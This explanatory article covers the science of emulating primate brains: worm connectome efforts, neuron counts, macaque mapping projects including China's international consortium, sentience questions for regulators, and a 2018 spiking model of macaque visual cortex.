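# Emulating the brains of monkeys and apes, and the precedent of great ape research bans

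## What a brain emulation is, and where monkeys and apes stand

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of one particular brain closely enough to behave as the original does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a technical roadmap for building one in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. Since then, neuroscientists have traced the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain and recorded about a million neurons at once in the cortex of a mouse, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). No one has emulated the brain of a monkey or an ape.

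Monkeys and apes have the brains most similar to ours, which makes a working copy of one attractive to medicine and neuroscience. Many countries forbid or tightly restrict experiments on great apes, while experiments on monkeys continue under licence.

### Maps, simulations and emulations

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. In the strict sense it records every synapse, the junction at which one neuron passes a signal to another. A coarser, mesoscale map shows the types of cell and where single neurons or small groups send their fibres, but not each synapse. Anatomists make a synaptic map from dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The result is a wiring diagram that does not record the neurons' activity.

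A brain simulation can be any computer model of brain activity, including one built from average data that copies no individual brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a model that matches what a system does without necessarily reproducing the internal processes behind it. An emulation, in their usage, matches the system's behavior because it implements the same internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

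The phrase "at some chosen level" doesn't specify how much detail an emulation needs. Nobody yet knows whether a faithful copy must include individual molecules or can stop at whole neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also treat faithfulness as a separate measurement, so a model can count as an emulation and still be a poor copy. A law covering emulations would therefore have to define how faithful a copy must be for the law to apply.

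### The worm that no one has fully copied

The best test of these distinctions is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons according to Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), or 300 according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and its nervous system is the smallest that anyone has seriously tried to emulate.

Biologists have had a map of the wiring of the worm C. elegans since 1986, when White and colleagues published one showing roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which join cells electrically. The work took 15 years, much of it spent following neurons across printed micrographs with coloured pens. The map was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male, so it did not show the wiring of any one worm. Later teams produced about ten more connectomes from individual worms and found that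 as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex.

After the worm's wiring had been mapped, a volunteer-driven project called OpenWorm set out in 2011 to reproduce its whole nervous system in software, neuron by neuron. In 2014 the project installed an early version in a Lego robot. The robot's sonar activated artificial versions of the worm's touch neurons, and the artificial motor neurons drove wheels instead of muscles. Stimulating the robot's nose made it stop, and touching the matching sensor made it move forward or back, though no one had programmed any particular behaviour into it. Birch, who describes himself as a fan of the project, calls the resemblance to a living worm superficial and reports that the full emulation he had expected did not arrive.

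The most advanced successor that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel (the pores through which electrical signals arise), and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid. The model worm senses its surroundings, moves, and senses the result. It reproduces little beyond the zigzag crawl by which a worm approaches an attractive chemical. Its makers checked their model neurons against direct electrical recordings for only five cells and inferred the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. As of September 2025, nearly forty years after the map, researchers had built several good simulations of the worm but no full emulation.

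### Why the wiring is not enough

Birch acknowledges that a lack of money is part of the explanation, and that nobody can tell where OpenWorm would be if it had received millions of dollars. But he thinks the deeper reason is that a connectome omits much of what a nervous system does.

First, a map shows that one neuron connects to another, but not how strongly the firing of the first affects the firing of the second. Cook and colleagues, who remapped both sexes of the worm in 2019, estimated the strength of each connection from the number of consecutive slices that each synapse spans. This is a reasonable proxy, but it measures the synapse's size rather than its effect.

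Strengths also change with experience. Worms learn to prefer odours they have encountered with food and to avoid temperatures they have encountered with harm. A model with fixed strengths could at best behave like a worm that never learns, and a map made from a dead animal does not contain the rules by which the living animal would have changed.

Single neurons also carry out computations internally. A worm steers towards a smell by sweeping its head from side to side, and it relies heavily on one neuron to do this. Part of the neuron's axon, the long fibre that carries signals, tracks the head's position in the sweep, while another part tracks the strength of the odour. The neuron combines the two internally to correct the worm's course. A wiring diagram shows this neuron as a single point with lines running in and out, and a model that does the same leaves out the calculation. Birch concludes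 that a full emulation would have to include detail below the level of the neuron.

Some signals do not follow the wiring, because neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on cells without a synapse to the releasing neuron. Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating neurons with light and recording how the others responded. The spread often differed from predictions based on the anatomy, and they traced the difference to signalling outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet accounts for neuropeptides.

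Recording the living nervous system in enough detail would fill in what the map lacks. Even in the worm, no large dataset covers 90 per cent of the neurons. One of the better ones, from about 60 freely moving animals, captured some 150 neurons in the head, at fewer than two readings a second. Simeon and colleagues took the opposite approach from OpenWorm and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, with no biology built in. Their networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to roughly two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

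These difficulties arise even in an animal that laboratories can breed cheaply by the thousand. In mammals, mapping the brain is the easier half of the task, because researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue. Recording every neuron of a living mammalian brain runs into physical limits, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope researchers can instead learn from small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, though nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

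### The primate family and its neurons

Primates include monkeys, apes, humans, and lemurs and their relatives. "Nonhuman primate" means any of these except humans, and in brain research it usually means a macaque or a marmoset. Both are monkeys, but not close relatives. Marmosets are small New World monkeys from South America, and *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* dates their last common ancestor with macaques and humans to about 43 million years ago. The line that led to mice split off around 80 million years ago.

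Apes are a different branch from monkeys. The great apes are chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, and the lesser apes are gibbons. Biologists also count humans as great apes, but in research laws the term excludes them. The rhesus monkey, which is prominent in medical research, is a macaque, not an ape.

Monkeys and apes differ enormously in the size of the brain an emulator would have to copy. The figures below are whole-brain counts of neurons only.

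| Animal | Group | Neurons | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Rodent | about 100 million | Round figure |
| Marmoset | New World monkey | 636 million | Count, give or take 116 million |
| Macaque | Old World monkey | 6.4 billion | Count, with no margin of error |
| Chimpanzee | Great ape | 28 billion | Estimate |
| Human | Human | 86 billion | Average of four brains |

The mouse figure is inferred from a remark by Zanichelli and colleagues that a million neurons is about one per cent of a mouse's brain. The chimpanzee estimate comes from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, which gives the gorilla 33 billion neurons. For the three primates with available figures, the total number of brain cells is about twice the neuron count, because brains also contain glia (supporting cells) and blood vessel cells. The total is about 1.2 billion cells for the marmoset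 and 13.5 billion for the macaque. For humans, *The uniqueness of the human brain* adds 84 billion other cells to the 86 billion neurons, for a total of 170 billion.

Authors often give separate figures for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, and this is another common source of confusion. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons for macaques and baboons, and estimates of about 8 billion for the chimpanzee and 9 billion for the gorilla and the orangutan. The human cortex has about 16 billion. Monkeys have far fewer neurons than great apes, both in the cortex and in the whole brain.

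These numbers are all less certain than they look. The usual method breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, then identifies the neurons by a marker protein that some types of neuron lack. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reexamined the data behind the famous human figure and found that it came from four brains, all from men aged 50 or over. Those data support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory applied the same technique to five elderly women and got an average between 61 and 73 billion, and no one has explained the discrepancy. Goriely adds that comparisons between species have the same sampling problem. The differences between entries in the table are large enough to make the ranking reliable, but no entry is reliable to its second digit.

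Brain weight would be a worse guide than neuron count, because primates pack their neurons into less space than rodents do. A chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) explains that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A macaque has roughly 60 times as many neurons as a mouse and some 20 million times as many as the worm.

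### Sentience, and the question for regulators

Birch defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. This is narrower than "consciousness" in some of its uses, since a creature whose experiences were all neutral would not qualify. Sentience does not require intelligence, self-awareness or a large brain, so the neuron counts above matter for how hard a primate would be to emulate, but hardly at all for whether the animal can suffer. Birch regards every adult vertebrate, including monkeys and apes, as a "sentience candidate", meaning a system with a realistic possibility of sentience that policy should not ignore. He does not count the worm as a candidate on present evidence, although he thinks it deserves further investigation.

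If a monkey's behaviour is a reason to believe that it feels pain, it is hard to dismiss the same behaviour in a faithful emulation of its brain, which would produce that behaviour through the same internal processes. Some philosophers and scientists reply that feeling depends on living tissue, or on events too small for the emulation to include. Birch grants that the second possibility is conceivable but holds that we should not gamble on it being true.

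Rules to manage that risk are already under discussion, and Birch has proposed licences for work that might create sentient machines. Meanwhile, large programmes, the most ambitious of them led from China, are mapping the brain of the macaque. The great ape bans suggest that societies will sometimes give up research on an animal because of what it is. But the bans protect apes, and macaques are monkeys, so the bans don't show that societies would give up research on a digital copy of a macaque's brain. If governments adopted rules against artificial sentience, would those rules restrict the emulation of primate brains?

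## Mapping the macaque brain

To emulate a macaque, researchers would need a map of one animal's connections down to the synapse. Nobody has made such a map. Anatomists have many coarser maps, the first of which they made by injecting tracers into living monkeys. Laboratories in China have added considerably to these since about 2020.

Mu-ming Poo, the neuroscientist who leads the Chinese effort, works at the mesoscale. He told the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2023) that this means 1 to 100 microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). A medical CT scan of the brain shows detail down to about a millimetre. Most synapses are less than a micron across, so a mesoscale map misses them.

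### Tracer injections and the first maps

Anatomists use retrograde tracing to learn which parts of the cortex send fibres to a given area. They inject a tracer into that area of a living monkey, where the fibre endings absorb it. The neurons then carry it back along their fibres to their cell bodies, which may be centimetres away. The anatomists later kill the animal, slice its brain and count the labelled cell bodies in every other area. Anterograde tracers travel the other way, from the cell body to the fibre's endings.

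The amount of tracer varies between injections, so raw counts of labelled neurons can't be compared across animals. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* describes the usual correction, which divides the number of labelled neurons in one source area by the number in the whole cortex outside the injected area. If an injection labels 10,000 neurons outside the injected area and 500 of them lie in one source area, the link from that area has a strength of 0.05. This fraction reflects how many neurons send fibres, but not how many synapses those fibres form.

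By 1991 anatomists had reported so many links between brain areas that keeping track of them had become a problem. *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (Felleman and Van Essen, 1991) gathered the results into a computerised database. It described 25 areas of the macaque's cortex that deal mainly or wholly with vision, and arranged them in a hierarchy by separating the links that carry signals up it from those that carry signals back down. Hilgetag and colleagues later showed that about 150,000 different hierarchies fitted the same data equally well, because the data did not fix the distance between levels.

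A later database, CoCoMac, graded many links as weak, moderate or strong. Markov and colleagues instead measured the strength of links numerically. They divided the cortex into 91 areas, injected tracers into 29 of them using 28 macaques, and found 1,615 links, according to *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes*. Link strengths span six orders of magnitude, according to *A macaque connectome for large-scale network simulations in TheVirtualBrain*, so a list of which areas connect leaves out most of the information. Links tend to be stronger between neighbouring areas than between distant ones.

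Markov's matrix is still incomplete. Each of the 29 injected areas could in principle receive fibres from the other 90, which makes 2,610 possible links, and the tracers revealed about 62 per cent of them. The matrix has no data on inputs to the other 62 areas, so it covers about a third of the links that could exist between the 91 areas. A single entry may also represent the fibres of a great many neurons.

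### Imaging a whole brain with light

Classic tracers often cannot distinguish one type of neuron from another, and they don't show the route a fibre takes through the brain. Many anatomists now use viruses instead. The virus carries the gene for a fluorescent protein into neurons at the injection site, and the protein spreads along their axons, which then glow under a microscope.

Viruses that label neurons well in mice do not always do so in monkeys. In *Mapping brain-wide excitatory projectome of primate prefrontal cortex at submicron resolution*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2022) tested three viruses in macaques. One labelled cell bodies within five days but no long fibres, and many of the infected neurons had died after about a month. A lentivirus still worked after nine months but labelled few fibres. An adeno-associated virus did best, showing bundles of fibres over several centimetres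 six weeks after the injection.

With this third virus, Yan and colleagues mapped the fibres that leave the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decision-making and, in humans, language. Their microscope resolved details smaller than a micron, but they measured fibre density by adding up the signal in squares 200 microns wide. They found many fibres running to other frontal areas and to the temporal lobe, but none running directly to the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, which processes vision.

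They then compared this map with diffusion MRI, which infers the direction of fibres from the movement of water molecules and is the only way to estimate such connections in a living brain. The two agreed in most places, but the scans suggested a bundle running to the back of the brain, where the virus had labelled nothing. Yan and colleagues propose that this route exists but passes through more than one synapse. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus*, which describes injections of two viruses into the same region, reports 7.7 per cent of the fluorescence in the occipital lobe. One of those viruses travelled backwards along fibres, so some of the signal may come from occipital neurons that send fibres to the injected region. Anatomists have not fully settled which lobes this region connects with, or how.

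The other obstacle was the size of the macaque brain, which has more than 200 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging a mouse's brain at a resolution of about a micron usually took days. In *High-throughput mapping of a whole rhesus monkey brain at micrometer resolution*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2021) used a faster microscope. They cut the brain into about 250 slices, each 0.3 millimetres thick, and made the slices transparent with chemicals. The microscope scanned each slice in continuous motion instead of stopping at every field of view, and finished the whole brain in 100 hours. The smallest element of the image measured 1 by 1 by 2.5 microns. Raw images from two brains came to more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Whole Brain Mapping of Primates Enters Micron Era* (2021).

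Software then has to rejoin the slices. The review *Whole-brain Optical Imaging* notes that some tissue data are lost at the cuts and that each slice warps differently. A fibre that runs the length of the brain may cross many of these joins.

Embedding the brain in a block avoids much of the problem. In fMOST (fluorescence micro-optical sectioning tomography), the instrument images the surface of the block, shaves that layer off and images the next, so successive layers stay roughly aligned. In macaques, the method produces voxels of 0.65 by 0.65 by 3 microns. With either technique, though, the microscope detects only neurons that a virus has labelled, so an image of the entire brain may show the fibres of only a tiny share of its neurons.

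### Following one neuron at a time

If a virus makes every neuron at an injection site glow, researchers can't tell the fibres apart. To follow individual neurons, they label only a few scattered cells, image the whole brain, and trace each axon through all its branches. The resulting record is called a projectome.

The largest such study in macaques that China's brain mappers have described appeared in *Cell* in July 2025. Lingfeng Gou, Yanzhi Wang and colleagues carried it out at the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology (CEBSIT), a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai, with a partner institute in Suzhou. They labelled neurons at 19 sites in the prefrontal cortex of crab-eating macaques and imaged the brains with fMOST. Their software, Gapr, traced the fibres automatically, and teams of people checked and corrected the results online. CEBSIT's *Single-neuron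 projectomes of macaque prefrontal cortex reveal primate-specific connectivity principle* (2025) reports 2,231 traced neurons, which the researchers sorted into 32 subtypes by where their axons went.

Some subtypes sent fibres to the parietal lobe and others to the temporal lobe, and neurons from different parts of the prefrontal cortex reached different parts of each lobe. Connections within the prefrontal cortex formed modules, which the researchers think may support working memory, the ability to hold something in mind for a few seconds. They also used AI to predict what each subtype does, based on anatomy alone.

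Macaque neurons had longer main axons than mouse neurons but fewer side branches, and the tufts at the ends of their axons were smaller relative to the size of the brain. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select movements, fibres ended in separate patches in the macaque but not in the mouse. CEBSIT describes the macaque neurons as structurally simpler, with more restricted targets. According to *Breakthrough could aid brain disease diagnosis, treatment* (Zhou 2025, China Daily), Shi Yongyong, the institute's acting director, said that this challenges the idea that higher species have more complex neurons.

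The finding matters for building a model macaque from mouse data, because a mouse neuron with a longer axon would branch in the wrong places. But it rests on a small sample from one region, since the 2,231 macaque neurons are only about one in every 2.9 million in the animal's brain. Gao and colleagues had earlier traced 6,357 prefrontal neurons in the mouse's much smaller brain and sorted them into 64 subtypes. Further tracing in macaques could well turn up subtypes that this study missed.

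The prefrontal study was one of ten that the group and its partners published in Cell, Neuron and Developmental Cell. More than 300 scientists took part, most from Chinese institutions and some from France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to Xinhua's *Chinese-led international team releases landmark findings on mesoscale brain mapping research* (2025). The papers cover reptiles, birds, rodents, monkeys and humans. One team divided the macaque claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex, into four subregions, each with its own cell types and connections. Another team mapped gene activity in the hippocampus, which forms memories, in people with and without Alzheimer's disease.

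Poo told Xinhua that the work had "successfully extended brain mapping from rodents to primates". Anatomists had been mapping macaque brains with tracers for decades, so the collection's contribution is single-cell detail.

### Cell types and the genes they use

Two neurons with similar fibres can behave differently if they make different ion channels or receptors. To sort neurons by their molecules, researchers measure which genes each cell is using. In spatial transcriptomics, they lay a thin slice of brain on a chip covered with microscopic spots, each carrying a DNA tag that identifies its position. RNA, which a cell makes when it uses a gene, sticks to the spots beneath the cell. Sequencing then shows which genes were in use and where in the slice.

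CEBSIT started a macaque atlas project in 2017 but could not map the cells of the whole brain, because the methods of the time measured too few cells at once. Chengyu Li, one of the researchers, then heard from collaborators about Stereo-seq, a version of the technique developed by the research arm of BGI, a Chinese genomics company. Chen, Sun and colleagues used it to map 264 types of cell across the cortex in *Single-cell spatial transcriptome reveals cell-type organization in the macaque cortex* (2023). The mixture of types varied between levels of the cortical hierarchy, and the fourth of the cortex's six layers contained types that appear to be specific to primates.

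The tissue came from the left hemispheres of three macaques. Xinmin Weekly reports 161 slices, each 10 microns thick, containing more than 40 million cells and yielding over 300 terabytes of data. Stacked, the slices would be about 1.6 millimetres thick, so the atlas samples the cortex at intervals.

In a more recent atlas of the ageing brain, *Multimodal brain cell atlas across the adult macaque lifespan*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,955,873 cell nuclei from eight brain regions of 23 crab-eating macaques, all female and some exceptionally old. They recorded gene activity and how open the DNA was to being read. They found an unexpected concentration of age-related change in the pons and medulla, the parts of the brainstem that join the brain to the spinal cord, and concluded that white matter (the brain's bundles of insulated fibres) is especially vulnerable to ageing. Because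 each monkey could contribute tissue at only one age, the study compared different animals, and some of the apparent effects of age may be differences between individuals.

Cell atlases do not record connections. They could still help with emulation if, as Zanichelli and colleagues hope, researchers learn to infer a neuron's function from its structure and molecules. That would require structural and molecular data from the same neurons. Neither the 2023 atlas, which covers gene activity, nor the 2025 prefrontal study, which covers fibres, has both, and the two describe different cells.

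Poo also plans to study the electrical activity that neither kind of map records. In 2023 he told Xinmin Weekly that within three years his team would publish a structural atlas showing connections in important regions. He said they would then work on a functional atlas, monitoring living cells, looking for regularities in their electrical activity and learning to control it. The prefrontal study fits the first part of that plan, but the functional work is much closer to what an emulator would need.

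### Synapses, and what the macaque maps lack

A synaptic map of a macaque brain would require electron microscopy and far thinner slices. At a thickness of 30 nanometres, each of the 250 slices that Xu and colleagues cut would become 10,000, for a total of 2.5 million slices from one brain. Researchers would then have to trace every fibre, including the great majority that no virus has made fluorescent.

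The best-known piece of primate cortex mapped this way is human. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which a surgeon had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The fragment contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. A macaque's brain has roughly 240,000 times as many cells.

Hongkui Zeng, director of the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, thinks a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain is achievable in 5 to 10 years, according to Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025). If she is right, a synaptic map of the mouse brain, which has 1/200 the volume of the macaque's, will be complete in the 2030s.

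The existing macaque maps are mesoscale, and most combine data from many animals. Markov's matrix draws on 28 monkeys and mixes left hemispheres with right. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* describes the marmoset equivalent, which comes from 143 injections in 52 animals. Pooling is hard to avoid with these methods. An anatomist can put only a few tracers into one brain before the labels become impossible to separate, and has to kill the animal to read the result, so covering the cortex takes many monkeys.

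Averaging the map over 28 monkeys is an advantage for most neuroscience, because researchers want to know about macaques in general, but it is a serious limitation for emulation. Even two closely matched worms can differ in much of their wiring, so the averaged map cannot be the wiring of any one of the monkeys. It can supply the connections for a simulation of a typical macaque, but not for an emulation.

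### Mapping in the United States, Japan and Europe

American researchers have concentrated on cell types. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of this work through its BRAIN Initiative. According to Zeng, the initiative has only just begun pilot studies of anatomical mapping alongside its molecular work. A US-based team has published an atlas of 4.2 million cells from the rhesus macaque, according to Live Science's *New 'atlas' of a monkey brain maps 4.2 million cells*. A network of 55 institutions, many of them outside the United States, then analysed more than 25 million cells from humans, macaques and marmosets to map the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum. The network plans to map the rest of the brain in all three species, according to Europa Press' *Un mapa de 25 millones de células cerebrales*.

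Japan's national programme, Brain/MINDS, chose the marmoset, whose brain weighs only about 8 grams. Skibbe, Rachmadi and colleagues (2023) put the programme's tracer data online with diffusion MRI in *The Brain/MINDS Marmoset Connectivity Resource*. *A high-throughput neurohistological pipeline for brain-wide mesoscale connectivity mapping* describes a related effort in which researchers place injections on a regular grid and cut each marmoset brain into about 1,700 slices. The marmoset may also be a better model than the macaque for some purposes. According to Global Times' *Chinese scientists identify human-like language pathway in marmoset brains*, Chinese researchers in May 2026 described a marmoset fibre bundle whose connections resemble those of the main human language pathway more closely than the macaque's do.

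Europe has mostly contributed shared infrastructure. EBRAINS, an online platform that grew out of the Human Brain Project, hosts atlases of several species. Balan, Zhu and colleagues made its macaque template by averaging scans from ten young adult macaques (*MEBRAINS 1.0*, 2024). According to The Scientist's *EBRAINS Crowdsources the Future of European Neuroscience*, the platform's managers planned to ask the European Commission for €32 million in June 2026, compared with the Human Brain Project's budget of €600 million.

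### The International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping

Before the Chinese programme began, Bohland, Wu and colleagues argued for a coordinated mesoscale map in model organisms in *A Proposal for a Coordinated Effort* (2009). China has since put far more state support behind primate research. Poo helped to shape the China Brain Project, which Science describes as one of the country's largest ever basic research projects. He and Qingming Luo, another member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also started a Mesoscopic Brain Connectome Project to map whole-brain connections in monkeys and humans, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Mesoscopic Brain Connectome Project (MBCP)* (2025).

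On 20 September 2025, scientists meeting in Shanghai launched the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, chaired by Poo. Its 25-year plan is to catalogue every cell type in the brains of marmosets, macaques and humans, along with each type's gene activity and the path of each cell's fibres. For humans, the members want separate maps of developing, adult, ageing and diseased brains from diverse populations. Marcello Rosa, a neuroscientist at Monash University and a member of the consortium, told Science that one could dismiss some of the aims as unattainable even in 25 years, but that the presentations had shown people working systematically through the technical problems.

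At the launch, Poo released a white paper setting out the first ten years of work. GMT8 Press' *Brain Atlas Plan for the next ten years has three main goals* (2025) summarises it. The consortium wants a mesoscale map of the connections in a whole primate brain, sorted by cell type, and an atlas of cell types in health and disease across the lifespan. It also wants a detailed three-dimensional map of synaptic structure to look for features linked to cognition, ageing and brain disease. The summary describes the connection map as "whole-brain", but not the synaptic map. A sample of synapses from selected regions would be enough to look for signs of disease, but not for emulation.

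By October 2025, nine institutions from Australia, China, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain had joined, along with more than 100 individual scientists from 25 countries. The Shanghai authorities and China's central government had promised money, but Poo said the amounts were still under negotiation. The money is meant to support a central hub that would image tissue at a resolution below a micron, supply research materials such as human brains from autopsies, and run a website for sharing data.

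No American institution had signed up. Tensions with China had deterred them, and the NIH had recently made it harder for American laboratories to work with foreign ones. Some American scientists take part as individuals, including David Kleinfeld of the University of California San Diego, who also co-wrote the 2009 proposal. Zeng attended the launch but did not become a member. She called the two countries' efforts "highly complementary" and hoped they could keep coordinating.

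Although the consortium is ultimately interested in the human brain, it has good reason to keep using monkeys. Human tissue comes from donors after death, and Andrew Parker of Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg, another member, told Science that it will never match the anatomy obtainable from animals. An anatomist can inject a virus into a living monkey, wait six weeks for the fibres to fill, and choose when to preserve the brain, none of which is possible with a human donor.

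National rules on animal experiments also affect the mapping. Cell atlases and electron microscopy need only a dead monkey's brain, but tracing long fibres and recording from electrodes inside the brain both require surgery on a live monkey. According to Science, researchers in China face fewer regulatory barriers to such invasive procedures. Poo instead attributes the country's lead to its high-resolution imaging facilities in Suzhou, Hainan and Shenzhen.

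Poo has promised that the consortium will meet or exceed the ethical standards of all its member countries, three of which belong to the European Union. Taken literally, this would hold every participating laboratory, including those in China, to the strictest rules of any member country. It would also remove much of the regulatory advantage that Science describes, at least for work done in the consortium's name. The Science article names nobody who would check that laboratories keep the promise, and a Chinese institute could presumably run the same experiment outside the consortium under Chinese rules alone.

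Scientists connected with the consortium have continued to publish in 2026. In June the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which is charting cell types in autopsied human brains, released an atlas of the human brainstem, according to DT Next's *Foreign secretary Misri underlines importance of BRICS collaboration at SGBC symposium* (2026). Poo co-authored the macaque lifespan atlas that appeared in August. Both draw on work that began before the consortium existed, so they are weak evidence of what it has added.

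## Simulating a macaque brain, and the distance to an emulation

Modellers have used mesoscale maps to build simulations, though these maps cannot support an emulation. They take the measured strength of the links between brain areas, fill gaps in the data with statistical rules, and run the resulting network on a computer. A model from 2018 shows the method and its limits in detail.

### A model of the visual cortex

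Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018) modelled the visual cortex in one hemisphere of a macaque in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*. They included 32 of the areas that Felleman and Van Essen listed in 1991. Some of these areas are not visual, but *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* describes them as strongly linked to visual areas. To keep the model small enough to run, they represented each area by a patch of one square millimetre, with as many neurons and synapses as a real patch of that size. The whole model has 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The same areas in a living macaque contain about 800 million neurons per hemisphere, so the model has roughly one neuron for every 190 in the animal.

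Each patch has four layers (one area has only three). Each layer has a group of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and a group of inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. All the neurons follow the same equation, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dV/dt = −(V − E)/τ + I/C

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, E is its resting voltage of −65 millivolts, I is the current arriving through its synapses, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest, and most of any deviation disappears within τ, which is 10 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −65 millivolts and does not respond to input for 2 milliseconds. An average excitatory signal from within the patch raises the voltage by 0.15 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs about 100 such signals,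 arriving almost together, to rise the 15 millivolts to its threshold.

The modellers worked out the wiring between areas in four steps. First, they linked two areas if either the CoCoMac database or the tracer study by Markov and colleagues had found a connection. They then set the number of synapses in each link from the fraction of labelled neurons in the tracer data or, where nobody had measured that fraction, by assuming that links weaken exponentially with distance. They used further tracer results to estimate which layers each link leaves and enters. Finally, they divided the synapses among types of neuron according to how much of each type's dendrites (the branches that receive signals) lies in each layer.

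The dendrite measurements came from cats, not macaques, and the wiring inside each patch is adapted from an earlier model based on the cat's visual cortex. Experiments had established whether a link exists for only 76 per cent of the pairs of visual areas. Within each group of neurons, the program chose the two ends of every synapse at random, so no neuron in the model corresponds to a particular neuron in any monkey.

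The first version did not behave like a cortex. Excitatory neurons in the two deepest layers hardly fired, and a small increase in their input made the whole network fire rapidly and in synchrony. Schmidt and colleagues calculated which connections contributed most to the problem and altered them within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, changing the number of inputs by 11.3 per cent on average. This is a sensible way to use incomplete data, but it means the wiring partly reflects the activity the modellers wanted.

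### How well it matched real monkeys

The modellers then varied the strength of the synapses between areas relative to those within them. With equal strengths, the areas hardly influenced one another. At twice the strength or more, the network eventually jumped to unrealistically high activity. Just below that point, at 1.9 times the strength, bursts of activity lasting up to several seconds spread irregularly from area to area.

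At this setting, the model's activity was close to that recorded from 140 neurons in the primary visual cortex of a lightly anaesthetised macaque. It reproduced the spread of firing rates and most of the rhythms, though it had too much activity between 20 and 40 cycles per second. The match depended heavily on the setting, as the error in the rhythms was 44 at a strength of 1.9, but 793 at 1 and 2,180 at 2.5.

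A second comparison used functional MRI scans of six lightly anaesthetised macaques to measure how closely the activity of any two brain areas rises and falls together. The correlation between the model's pattern and the monkeys' average pattern was 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. The wiring alone gave 0.34, so simulating the network's activity improved the match somewhat.

A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between pairs of areas. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this is as good as the data allow, because the six monkeys' patterns correlated with one another at only 0.31 on average. The model's correlation with single monkeys was 0.39, so it resembles a macaque at least as closely as one macaque resembles another, although noise in the scans probably accounts for some of the difference between animals. An emulation would have to pass a harder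 test by matching the monkey it copies better than it matches the others.

The model simulates only a resting brain. Random spikes replace the signals from the eyes and the rest of the brain, providing about 35 per cent of each neuron's input. The strengths of the synapses never change, so the model cannot learn. Its makers think random wiring within groups is unlikely to be enough for a brain to perform its computations. A supercomputer needed about 12 minutes to simulate one second of activity, and the longest run covered 100 seconds.

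Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum features that a model needs to count as an emulation. The table compares them with the 2018 model.

| Feature | Minimum for an emulation | The 2018 macaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Statistical rules based on partial tracer data |
| Coverage | Roughly the whole body | Patches of 32 areas in one hemisphere |
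| Cell types | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons only |
| Change with experience | Connections that change, grow and disappear | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation (chemicals that adjust whole circuits) | Several interacting systems | None |
| Time step | Microseconds or less | 100 microseconds |

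The model falls short of an emulation on every row. Its makers wanted to learn how the cortex's wiring shapes its activity, not to copy a brain.

### More neurons, or more data

Size was already a minor obstacle in 2018, when Schmidt and colleagues noted that a model with all 800 million neurons would fit on the largest supercomputers. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later human version that two members of the 2018 team worked on.

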